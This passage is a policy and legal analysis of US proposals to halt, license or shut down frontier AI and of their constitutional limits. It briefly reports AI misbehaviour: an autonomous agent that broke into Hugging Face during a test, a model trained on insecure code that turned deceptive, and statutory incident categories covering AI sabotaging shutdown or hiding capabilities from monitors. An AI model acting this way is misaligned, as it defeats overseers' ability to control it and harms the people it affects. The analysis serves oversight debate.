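The wartime record of atomic secrecy is discouraging. In 1944 the Manhattan Project's internal history stated that prompt action had kept spies from obtaining any substantial amount of information. FAS's *Garwin on Strategic Security Challenges to the US* calls that belief mistaken and cites an earlier report of more than 1,500 leaks from the project. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

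The wartime spies were at work before Congress passed a born-secret rule, so their success does not show that such a rule fails. The failure was in guarding secrets among people authorized to know them, and a born-secret rule adds little against spies of that kind because it mainly extends control to outsiders. An AI law would have the same limit. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) concludes that protecting weights from foreign adversaries would take unprecedented security, and compares the task with Los Alamos, a town that appeared on no map. AI laboratories are far less isolated. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* is still recommending that federally funded research centers draw up common guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility.

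Defenders of secrecy can reply that it only has to slow the spread of knowledge. A rival who must rediscover a method loses time, and a government may need that time to prepare or negotiate. Scher partly agrees. He expects that protecting algorithms and data would delay covert projects at first, but that governments could not remain sure those projects hadn't caught up.

The delay might be short. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Secrecy could lengthen that a little if Chinese developers had been relying on American papers, but hardly at all if they were doing their own research. Hydrogen bombs spread slowly, but it is difficult to say how much of that was due to secrecy, which was imperfect, because scarce material was also controlled and building the bombs required heavy industry.

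A born-secret rule may become more useful as AI systems take over AI research. Thousands of software agents could produce new methods faster than officials could read them. An ordinary classification system, which relies on officials to review each result, would always be behind, while a born-secret rule would cover each result as soon as an agent wrote it down. But the agency would then accumulate secret results that nobody had judged worth keeping secret.

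### Who could continue

For anyone who wants to halt AI, the more basic objection is that secrecy leaves the company holding the secret free to keep working. The law might even protect that company's lead, because competitors could no longer copy its methods. Anthropic already does something similar by choice. According to America First Policy Institute's *Expert Insights*, Anthropic's Fable is a version of Mythos with reduced abilities in several areas, including AI research. The public therefore got a weaker research assistant than the one Anthropic kept for itself and a selected group.

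Secrecy also makes it harder to check the people who hold the secret information. Guariglia (2026), in a statement for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, says that secrecy in the government's own use of AI keeps training data and decision-making processes from independent auditors and people who want to sue, and that the public may never hear about illegal acts or mistakes. The voluntary testing program of June 2026 has a small version of this problem. R&D World reports that a classified benchmark determines which models the program covers, so outsiders can't easily tell whether officials have set the benchmark sensibly. Under a secrecy law for AI, a scientist who thought a company's new method was dangerous might be unable to say why in public.

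Forbidding the research as well as its publication, as Article VIII does, closes the gap but makes the law much harder to enforce, because research, unlike publication, often isn't visible. Scher lists 28 ways of checking for forbidden research or helping to prevent it. Some are familiar, such as rewards for whistleblowers; he cites a US securities program that has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Others, such as monitoring what chips are computing, still need significant development. He guesses that making the research a crime would cut the total effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, but calls the figure speculative. He also warns that governments could misuse these tools to suppress legitimate research or spy on their opponents.

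Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem for such a ban. For now, a hidden project needs chips and skilled people, any of whom might report it. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, the project would need only the chips.

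## Bills that would license, pause or shut down frontier AI

The main AI bills before Congress would have officials test frontier models, shut them down after a serious incident, or stop companies from training them. None would make research secret. Congress had enacted none of these bills by early December 2026, and any still pending when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

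The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the department's cybersecurity agency, order a company to shut down an AI system. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House on July 23, 2026.

The bill covers a system if it was developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices, and if the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue test excludes a new model, which earned nothing the year before. The department might avoid this by counting revenue from the company's earlier models or by changing the definition. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the cybersecurity agency would write the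 rules on which companies and models the bill covers.

Each covered company would need the technical ability to stop its model from answering requests, cut off users, suspend particular accounts, and shut the model down. It would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it. Four kinds of event count:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
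- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Events during structured testing do not count. That includes red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws.

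The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before determining that an incident has occurred. The Secretary can then order "proportionate" action, up to a complete shutdown, without first giving the company a hearing. The company must preserve the model weights, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it has obeyed. It has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider but must comply in the meantime. The request fails if the Secretary does not answer within five days. The company can also petition the D.C. Circuit appeals court within 60 days of the order. After notice and an opportunity for a hearing, the department can fine a company up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an order.

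The bill sets no end date for an order. A company that fixes the problem after the 48 hours have passed has no formal way to ask the department to lift the order. By contrast, the owner of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant could submit a plan for restarting it.

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill might not have applied, because the breach began inside a structured test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The Secretary could argue that the test ended once the agent reached another company's computers. OpenAI could answer that it had prompted its models to attempt advanced hacking and the agent was still pursuing that goal. Even if the Secretary won that argument, the unreleased model might fall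 outside the bill, which covers only systems that a company offers to others.

The bill also leaves out open-weight models. In an article posted by his office, Rep. Ted Lieu calls them a difficult problem.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. House Democrats had just elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post, and he wanted Congress to pass the bill before the session ended.

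### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas would go much further. It would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence, and would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Sanders' office announced the bill on September 3, 2026, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and the two lawmakers unveiled it on September 23.

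It would also pause work on less powerful systems. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the pause would start immediately and cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more calculations. It would end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A company would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. The company would also have to submit a plan before development and get approval before release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would ban systems with certain warning signs, including the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people, or modify their own functions.

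The definition of superintelligence may be broader than the name suggests. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill by Sanders and Casar, defines the term to include systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that some current models already meet that description. The definition also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

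A company that broke the law would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", and a person could get up to 20 years in prison. The summary describes this maximum as similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but it is lower than the 25-year minimum that 42 U.S.C. 2272 sets for developing or possessing an atomic weapon without authority. The maximum for that offense is life. Running a reactor without a license carries up to ten years, or life if the person meant to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The sponsors may have meant 18 U.S.C. 832, which sets a 20-year maximum for helping a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons program. The reactor penalty is probably the fairer comparison for training a model without permission, and the bill's maximum is twice that ten-year term.

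Sanders and Casar's summary mentions no hearing or appeal and gives no deadline for ending the pause. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. The bill had no number on the day of its release.

### The Senate's testing bills

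The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. It would have covered models that were trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, accessible to Americans, and either general-purpose or specialized in fields such as biology or hacking. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the bill as S. 5616 in December 2024, and it lapsed about two weeks later when that Congress ended.

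Before releasing such a model, the developer had to run an evaluation designed by the office and submit the results. The office could then open a review, which it had to finish within 90 days. It had five more days to prohibit the release, with an explanation, if the model posed chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks that the developer had not done enough to reduce. The developer could ask for another 90-day review, or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who also had 90 days. A company that used every step could wait about nine months for a final answer. The office could not require tests for other risks, such as a model escaping human control.

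S. 5616 comes closest to the statutory power to block unsafe deployments that Anthropic called for in June 2026. The bill required officials to find a specific risk and give reasons.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a weaker power in S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill would require anyone developing a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations to take part in an Energy Department testing program. The department could demand the model's code, training data and weights. A developer that refused could not release the model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill itself provides no hearing or appeal.

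The department could not block a model over its test results, so a developer that cooperated could release one that failed every test. Officials would write a report on the risks and recommend ways to contain them. They would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and develop options that could include nationalization. The testing program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

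Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that the bill provides no new funding or formal regulatory power, but considers it regulation in practice because it requires companies to provide information and includes fines. That is somewhat overstated, since a regulator normally has standards that companies must meet. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists no action on the bill after September 29, 2025, when the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee.

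### Other bills and the next Congress

Members of Congress have also proposed narrower measures. Giella (2026) reports in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* that in September the Senate blocked a bill by Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican. His AI Emergency Button Act would have required developers to build in a way for people to shut their systems down. Representatives Mike Lawler and Josh Gottheimer have proposed the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for tracking AI agents and revoking their access. In March, Sanders took a more indirect approach with *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would stop new data centers until Congress passed AI safeguards.

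The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, as introduced by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers in areas such as outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19, Trahan published an outline that would instead preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal law does. Lieu also wants states to be able to exceed federal standards.

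Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, so these bills may do better in 2027. But President Trump said before the elections that he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost its majority, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. The public may be more open to a pause than the president is. Klaassen and Frazier cite a September poll in which half of US adults said AI companies should pause development.

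### The bills beside the 1954 Act

| Power | 1954 Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | S. 2938 (2025) | S. 5616 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid publication | Restricted Data rules | No | No secrecy rule announced | Weights only, if the developer refuses testing | Weights only, if the office prohibits release |
| Stop development | Licenses for reactors, plants and material | No | Permanent ban, immediate pause, then charters | No | No |
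| Withdraw a system in use | Safety orders, suspension and revocation | Yes, after an incident | Supervised removal of dangerous capabilities | Only through fines for refusing testing | No, since review comes before release |
| Take possession | Recapture of material and operation of plants | No, but the company must preserve the weights | Supervised destruction of superintelligence | Access to weights for testing | No |
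| Inspect | Reports, inspections and subpoenas | Incident reports, subpoenas, and checks after an order | Monitoring at every stage | Code, data and weights on request | Test results and reports from developers and data centers |

Only Sanders and Casar's bill would stop development, and nuclear licensing depends on the power to do that. The other bills focus on a model's release or what happens afterward, when the weights already exist and someone may be able to copy them.

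### A dangerous result halfway through training

Suppose a large American company is halfway through training a model that nobody outside the company can access. The training run has already used 2 × 10²⁶ calculations, worth more than $100 million. An internal evaluation then shows that the model can guide someone with little training through making a biological weapon.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the company would not have to tell anyone about the result, both because a dangerous capability is a covered incident only if the model hides it or acts on it and because the result came from structured testing. The company could finish the run and release the model. If someone then used the model to kill ten people, the Secretary could order a shutdown that day.

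Sanders and Casar's pause would have prevented the run from starting. After the pause, the company would need a charter and would have submitted a plan, and the new department would be monitoring the training. The capabilities the bill would ban include helping to design biological weapons, and the department could supervise the removal of that capability. Whether it could do so within days would depend on the rules it had written.

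Under S. 2938, the Energy Department could demand a half-trained model's weights and test them itself. But the company would have to hand over information only on request, and officials might not know what to ask for. If their tests confirmed that the model was dangerous, they could write a report but could not stop the rest of the training run.

S. 5616 would have required the company to report on its testing during training, so the office might have learned of the result early. The office could later have prohibited the release, because biological weapons were one of the risks it could consider. But the company could still have finished training. It could also have used the model privately, because the bill defined deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody. S. 2938 has the same definition.

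A regulator with the NRC's powers could stop the run more easily. It could treat the evaluation result as a newly discovered condition that would have justified refusing the original license, and suspend the run immediately on safety grounds. The company would then have to show that it could continue safely.

### A license or an emergency order

An emergency power places little burden on companies until something goes wrong. A licensing requirement delays every covered project, including harmless ones, but it gives officials information before an accident and companies a reason to cooperate. Because the Peach Bottom nuclear plant needed a license, the NRC could close it without waiting for an accident.

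The Kill Switch Act requires the Secretary to show that an incident has already happened. Elsewhere, the bill describes a better trigger, which is evidence of a "credible risk" of an incident. It tells the Secretary to consider making companies build graduated controls for use when there is such evidence, such as slowing a model down or disabling one capability. But the Secretary could not order a company to use those controls until an incident had occurred.

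As a middle course, a bill could require companies above a threshold to report dangerous results within a few days, and let officials briefly pause a training run while they examine the evidence. This would cover the biological weapons case without requiring a license for every run. But it would depend heavily on the companies' honesty, since officials without a standing role might not know a test had taken place.

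### Computing power, money or capability

Before a training run starts, its developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use, and so can tell whether a law with a threshold based on the number of calculations applies. Safety depends on the model's capability, but nobody can measure that reliably until at least part of the training is complete. S. 5616 used computing power to decide who needed a review and capability to decide the outcome, which seems the most workable combination.

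A fixed limit on training calculations becomes less useful as training methods improve. If the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, as in the estimate Scher and colleagues cite, a model that needed 10²⁶ calculations in December 2024 would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later. The Sanders bill's limit of 10²⁵ would therefore cover models about as capable as those S. 5616 was written for.

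The Kill Switch Act's $100 million threshold would also permit more computation as prices fell. In Scher and colleagues' example, sixteen H100 chips finish 10²² calculations in about a week, which implies that 10²⁶ calculations take about 27 million chip-hours. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, they would cost about $80 million, so $100 million currently buys somewhat more than 10²⁶ calculations. If prices fell by half, a company could do twice as many calculations before the bill applied, and each calculation would also achieve more.

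Someone therefore has to update the threshold. Lieu and Moran would let the department do it every year. Under S. 2938, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would not take effect until Congress approved it by law. S. 5616 only let the Commerce Secretary recommend changes to Congress. Letting the department update the threshold itself makes it easier to keep up with the technology, but also lets officials extend a shutdown power to companies that Congress never considered.

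### A commission or a department

All four bills give the power to an official who answers to the president. The NRC, by contrast, has five commissioners who serve fixed terms and vote on major decisions, such as the one to let Peach Bottom reopen. No more than three of them may come from the same party.

A commission makes a politically motivated shutdown harder because several people have to agree to it. A commission may also be slower, but this matters less if it lets its staff issue urgent orders and reviews them afterward. The NRC is a commission, and it acted quickly at Peach Bottom.

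A new agency of either kind would need time to hire people who understand frontier models. S. 5616 allowed 180 days to set up its office and exempted up to 50 staff from the usual civil service rules on hiring and pay. S. 2938 gives the Energy Department 90 days to start testing. The sponsors may have chosen the department because it has long experience with nuclear secrets and runs large laboratories.

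### How long the rules would take

White House review and public comment on a major federal rule can take 210 to 240 days in total, not counting drafting, according to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*. Lieu and Moran's bill gives the department 90 days for the first rules and requires it to revise them every year, without exempting it from review or public comment. The department would probably miss the first deadline, and might have to start each revision soon after finishing the last one.

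Companies would not have to maintain a shutdown capability until those rules were in place. The Secretary could probably use the emergency power to order a shutdown before then, soon after the bill became law, because the bill itself defines the companies, systems and incidents covered. Companies could therefore face a shutdown order before any rule specified how to prepare for one.

S. 5616 gave its office a year to write regulations and design the evaluation. A 90-day review would have followed, so the office might not have blocked its first model until about fifteen months after enactment.

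Delay has the opposite effect under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The pause starts at once and lasts until the new department is ready, so slow rulemaking prolongs it. That gives the industry a strong reason to help write the rules, but opponents of AI could keep the pause in place without another vote, for example by refusing to fund the department. An end date that Congress could extend would prevent this, though companies might then wait for the date to pass.

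### Objections to halt authority

Klaassen and Frazier consider it dangerously unclear when a shutdown would be justified, and the Kill Switch Act's text supports them. Its loss-of-control scenarios include a system disobeying its developer or operator in any "high-stakes context", which the bill does not define. If a hospital's scheduling assistant ignored an instruction about appointment lengths, the Secretary might have the legal basis for an order. S. 2938's definition is even broader, covering any deviation from the rules that designers or operators set. However, that bill uses the definition only to guide what officials test for.

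Nuclear law also relies on broad phrases, such as "inimical to the common defense and security", but the AEC and the NRC clarified those phrases over decades of rules and hearings. An AI agency would be applying its definitions for the first time in an emergency. The Kill Switch Act does require a response in proportion to the incident, but Congress could reduce the problem by allowing full shutdowns only for severe harm, or a credible threat of it, and more limited measures for lesser incidents.

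Bill Gates, a founder of Microsoft, objects to the whole discussion. Giella quotes him as saying that AI systems cannot yet seize computers and resist being shut down, and that lawmakers should require monitoring instead. He is probably right that most companies can already switch off models on their own servers, as Anthropic did within hours in June. A required shutdown mechanism is therefore less important, but it is still an open question who should be able to order a company to use it and what happens if the company refuses.

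Another worry is that hackers or a foreign government could seize the shutdown mechanism and turn off a system that hospitals or banks depend on. The Kill Switch Act reduces this risk by leaving the controls with the company, so the department could only order a shutdown, not carry it out. An attacker might still steal a company's controls, but could try that without the law. An attacker could also stage an incident to get the department to order a shutdown. Officials would need time to investigate before acting, which is hard to reconcile with the speed an emergency power is meant to provide.

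The risk of political abuse is more serious, as Judge Lin's ruling on the government's retaliation against Anthropic suggests. Under the Kill Switch Act, the president can dismiss the Secretary and both officials the Secretary must consult, and the company's first appeal goes back to the Secretary. An order could require the company to suspend any account the Secretary identified as likely to break the law or the company's own terms of service. A hostile administration could use this power against a newspaper or a campaign, although the D.C. Circuit could review the order. The bill also exempts the company's nonpublic submissions from freedom of information laws, so the public might not learn what evidence the Secretary had.

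Supporters can reply that officials can already pressure AI companies with fewer limits than the bill would impose, as the June export order showed. The bill would require a finding and a report to Congress. Those requirements would help only if Congress also stopped officials from using export law for the same purpose, which the bill does not do.

Halting AI would also deprive people of its potential benefits. Casar answers that his bill would not pause all AI systems, and Roll Call reports that he is excited about possible medical breakthroughs. A specialized model for drug discovery might stay below 10²⁵ calculations, but many researchers now use general-purpose models, and the pause would delay better versions of those. Withdrawing a model already in use would do more immediate harm. The Kill Switch Act would have the department consider requiring companies to keep a backup or an earlier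 version ready. As far as their sponsors have described them, none of the bills would compensate companies for a halt.

Politicians are most divided over the objection that foreign developers would continue. Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". According to Roll Call, Casar said that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Sanders and Casar's bill would make such agreements US policy, but the pause would not wait for one. Sanders compares the task to Ronald Reagan's nuclear arms treaty with the Soviet Union. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, which suggests there would be little time to negotiate a treaty.

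A power to withdraw models is less of a problem because it can apply to foreign companies that sell to Americans. S. 5616 covered any large enough model that people in the United States could use, and the Kill Switch Act makes no exception for foreign companies. Neither bill could be used to withdraw a foreign company's open-weight model once Americans had downloaded it. Such a model may be the easiest replacement for users to find after the government shuts down the one they were using.

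## Constitutional limits on an AI halt statute

A clear statute would satisfy the major questions doctrine, but courts could still strike it down for violating the Constitution. Freedom of speech is the main obstacle to forbidding publication, and it may also limit licensing and withdrawal. If the government takes possession of chips or weights, the Fifth Amendment requires it to pay for them. Due process restricts how officials withdraw a system or suspend a license, and the Fourth Amendment restricts inspections. Limits on what Congress can delegate apply to all five powers, though courts rarely enforce those limits.

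### Computer code as speech

A court would first have to decide whether the statute restricts speech at all. The closest precedents come from disputes over computer code.

In the 1990s, US export rules treated strong encryption software as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, needed a license to post his encryption program, Snuffle, where foreigners could read it. A federal judge ruled for him in 1996, and a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed in 1999. The panel reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to explain ideas to one another. It concluded that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, and a badly designed one, because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline, and provided no adequate court review.

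In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit took a similar view in the case of a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs for his course. It held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a program Eric Corley had posted that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that the program was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order was aimed at the program's ability to unlock discs.

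*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher 2025) finds that courts since *Bernstein* have often upheld restrictions on software. One court let prosecutors charge an engineer with illegally exporting nuclear simulation software, despite his argument that code is speech. Others upheld limits on sharing files for 3D-printed guns. These courts disagreed about whether software is speech, but they all thought the government had good enough reasons to regulate what the software did.

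Mark and Scher also read *Bernstein* as denying protection to object code, the machine-readable version, but the panel expressly left that question open. In any case, the decision is weak precedent because the full Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court could rule again.

### Papers, training code and weights

Research papers count as speech under any theory, so a born-secret rule for AI would face its most serious constitutional challenge when applied to them. Mark and Scher find broad precedent for protecting academic research but think courts might give less protection to research by companies. That distinction may not help the government much, because commercial speech, the less protected category, mainly covers advertising, and a technical paper from OpenAI does not offer to sell anything.

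Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training code too. Engineers write it in readable languages such as Python, discuss it with one another, and learn similar techniques in graduate courses. But the right to publish code does not include a right to run it. A ban on training runs above 10²⁵ calculations would apply regardless of the code's content, and a company could still publish its code in a journal.

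A court would more likely judge such a ban by the test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968) than treat it as a restriction on the press. In *O'Brien*, the Supreme Court upheld a protester's conviction for burning his draft card. The test allows the government to restrict conduct if it has an important reason unrelated to expression and burdens speech no more than necessary. A developer could compare the ban to rationing printing presses, and in 1983 the Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink because it singled out the press. But chips have many other uses, and a limit on dangerous training has an obvious purpose besides controlling opinion. The power to stop development therefore seems fairly secure against a free-speech challenge.

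Model weights are harder to classify. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably does not protect them, because people don't use them to express ideas to each other. Nobody discusses trillions of parameters one by one, and the numbers are instructions for a machine. But that can't be the whole test, because a digital music file is also a list of numbers that only a machine can read, and the government could not ban a protest song just for being stored that way.

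A better argument for their conclusion is that weights hold no particular message, unlike a music file, which holds a song that someone chose to record. Weights can produce a sermon, a recipe or malware, depending on the user's request. Whether they deserve protection may therefore depend on whether their outputs do.

### Who speaks when a model answers

*Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (Volokh, Lemley and Henderson, 2023) argues that the First Amendment should protect a model's answers, mainly because of its users' rights to listen and to speak. A company's own First Amendment claim may be harder to establish, the paper argues, when the model writes something the company could not have predicted. Mark and Scher largely agree about users. They think the law will probably protect text that a person makes with a model as that person's own speech, but they doubt that courts will treat the model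 itself as a speaker.

Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, argues that nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating when a model answers. A company builds a model that can produce almost any statement, including ones its engineers have never considered or would reject. A user asks a question because the answer will be new. Salib compares the company to a parent, whose child's words are not the parent's speech. He would still give the answers some protection, as something people want to hear or as a tool for producing their own speech, but under tests the government can pass more easily.

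Supreme Court precedent on listeners' rights supports both sides. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law that made Americans request foreign communist propaganda in writing before the post office would deliver it. The American readers had First Amendment rights even though the foreign writers did not. Seven years later, the Court let the government deny a visa to a Belgian Marxist whom American professors had invited to speak, requiring only a legitimate reason. An order cutting off a popular model looks more like *Lamont*, since it would affect people in the United States who want to read the model's answers.

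Some participants in this debate have a stake in it. Salib advises the Center for AI Safety and writes that strong First Amendment protection would threaten the safety laws he thinks necessary. On the other side, TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) calls it obvious that AI outputs are expressive and compares fear of chatbots to earlier panics over new media. Aswad's *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers* (2026) describes scholars as still divided.

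The first US ruling on whether a chatbot's output is speech came in May 2025, in a suit over a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. The federal judge let the company rely on its users' First Amendment rights but found that it had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. At that early stage of the case, she was "not prepared" to hold that they are. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, notes that the case settled without a definitive answer and argues that many outputs deserve protection.

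In a second case, which may go further, a woman whose husband died in a mass shooting at Florida State University says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI has raised the First Amendment as a defense (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). In July, *Does AI Have Speech Rights?* (Navaroli, 2026) described the litigation as still in its early stages. It also reports that in June a German court, whose ruling has no force in the United States, held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries, which the court called the result of an algorithm.

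Judge Lin's August ruling for Anthropic also leaves open whether a model's answers are speech. She protected the company's public criticism of the government, which is speech regardless of the answer to that question.

Even if the First Amendment fully protected AI output, the government could still regulate some of it. Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, accepts that the usual exceptions to free speech, such as defamation, would apply to AI. A law against one narrow kind of dangerous answer would be more likely to survive a constitutional challenge than an order withdrawing the whole model, because the order would also block harmless answers.

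### Forbidding publication

Mark and Scher divide prior restraints into two kinds. A classic prior restraint bans publication outright, as the order against *The Progressive* did. An administrative one requires a license before publication. They place a secrecy law for AI research in the classic category, which courts presume unconstitutional.

They add that calling research secret restrains nobody until the government enforces the label. In practice, a criminal penalty would restrain many authors before any official acted. A law that forbids publishing until an agency releases the material would also work much like England's old system of licensing books. Oakes traces the American hostility to prior restraint to that system and quotes Alexander Bickel's remark that "[a] criminal statute chills, prior restraint freezes".

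To enforce such a law with an injunction, the government would probably have to prove direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Mark and Scher treat this as the Supreme Court's test, though only two justices in the Pentagon Papers case signed the opinion it comes from. Justice William Brennan, also in the majority, wanted stricter proof that publication would "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something comparable to endangering a troopship at sea.

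Suppose a researcher plans to publish a method that makes training ten times cheaper, and the government predicts that it will lead to an AI system nobody can control. For that to happen, someone would have to adopt the method, obtain enough chips, train a far more capable model, lose control of it, and fail to stop it in time. Even if each step had an 80 percent chance of following the last, the chance of all five would be about 33 percent, which is alarming but well short of certainty. As with Morland's article, the harm would also depend on other people's later decisions, so only the word "irreparable" clearly fits.

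The government could borrow Warren's "disparity of risk" argument and his point that time can be decisive. He gave the example of Hitler's V-1 and V-2 weapons, which became operational too late to change the outcome of the war. But these arguments concern the size of the loss and the value of delay, not the likelihood of harm. Mark and Scher find no clear precedent for a prior restraint based on a speculative risk, even a risk to human existence.

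### Do the 2026 incidents change the evidence?

Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI, whereas in 1979 the government could point to the effects of hydrogen bombs. The government now has more to show a judge. An agent built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which makes it harder to dismiss unauthorized action by AI systems as theoretical. The suit over the Florida shooting alleges that a chatbot contributed to deaths, though no court has found that it did.

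These events strengthen the case for supervising models more than the case for censoring research. In each, the alleged harm came from a system someone was running, not from a published paper, so a judge deciding whether to block a paper would still have to accept most of the five-step chain.

The cryptographic weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in December come closest to meeting the test. If a paper described a practical attack on encryption that banks use today, a criminal could carry it out the same week without training a model. The harm would be direct and perhaps immediate, and nobody could make the attack secret again. These weaknesses might not qualify, since the companies saw no immediate threat. An injunction would also do little if other researchers were about to find the same attack, and AI makes that more likely.

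A narrower secrecy law could avoid most of this difficulty by relying on consent. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a secrecy agreement against a former intelligence officer who had published a book without approval, even though the government conceded for purposes of the case that the book contained no secrets. Congress could require similar agreements from researchers who want classified data or government computing power. The law would not bind researchers who sought neither, the group a born-secret rule is meant to cover.

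### What a licensing law would need

If AI training and model weights are not speech, Congress could license them much as it licenses reactors. If a court decides they are speech, the test would depend on why the government restricts them. A rule that targets the content of speech must pass strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a close fit between the rule and that interest. Otherwise, the court would apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important interest and a reasonable fit.

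Unlike a compute threshold, a test of whether a model will explain how to make a virus probably depends on content, since the examiner has to read the answers. Mark and Scher recommend basing such tests on the risk categories that OpenAI and Anthropic already use, which would help show that the law targets only the most dangerous information. They acknowledge that training a model to change one behavior can change others. In one experiment, a model trained to write insecure code became malicious and deceptive in unrelated conversations. A developer could argue that a safety rule would similarly alter what its model says about politics.

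Mark and Scher rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) to show that courts accept security reasons for limiting speech. In that case, the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups even training in peaceful conflict resolution, and did not require proof that an attack was imminent. The comparison with open-weight models is weaker than they suggest. The ban covered only help given to particular groups or in coordination with them. It did not cover independent speech, and a developer who posts weights for anyone to download is not working with a terrorist group.

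*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) helps the government more. The Court upheld a law that would ban the video app, which had about 170 million American users, unless its Chinese parent company sold it. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied and used intermediate scrutiny. They found that the risk of China collecting users' data justified the law, and they gave weight to the government's predictions about national security. The government could cite this decision to defend a law that withdrew an AI model because of its hacking ability, provided that officials were not really objecting to the views expressed in the model's output.

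Licensing speech also requires procedural safeguards. Most of them come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which a Baltimore theater owner showed a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. Mark and Scher list four:

- clear standards for granting or refusing a license
- a prompt decision
- review by a court
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal

Nuclear licensing does not meet the last requirement, as the Peach Bottom shutdown showed. An AI agency with the NRC's powers could keep a model off the market until its developer proved it harmless, but *Freedman* would require the agency to prove the danger. In 1990, three justices would have relaxed this rule for business licenses, because a company that needs a license to operate has a strong incentive to sue. Their opinion would help an AI agency, but it did not win a majority.

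The deadlines would also be a problem for several of the bills. S. 5616 allows a delay of up to nine months, which is a long time to hold back speech, and Sanders and Casar's pause has no deadline. Their bill therefore depends on courts treating large training runs as conduct rather than speech. That seems likely, but a company that could show its training runs were speech would have a strong case against the bill.

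### When a halt becomes a taking

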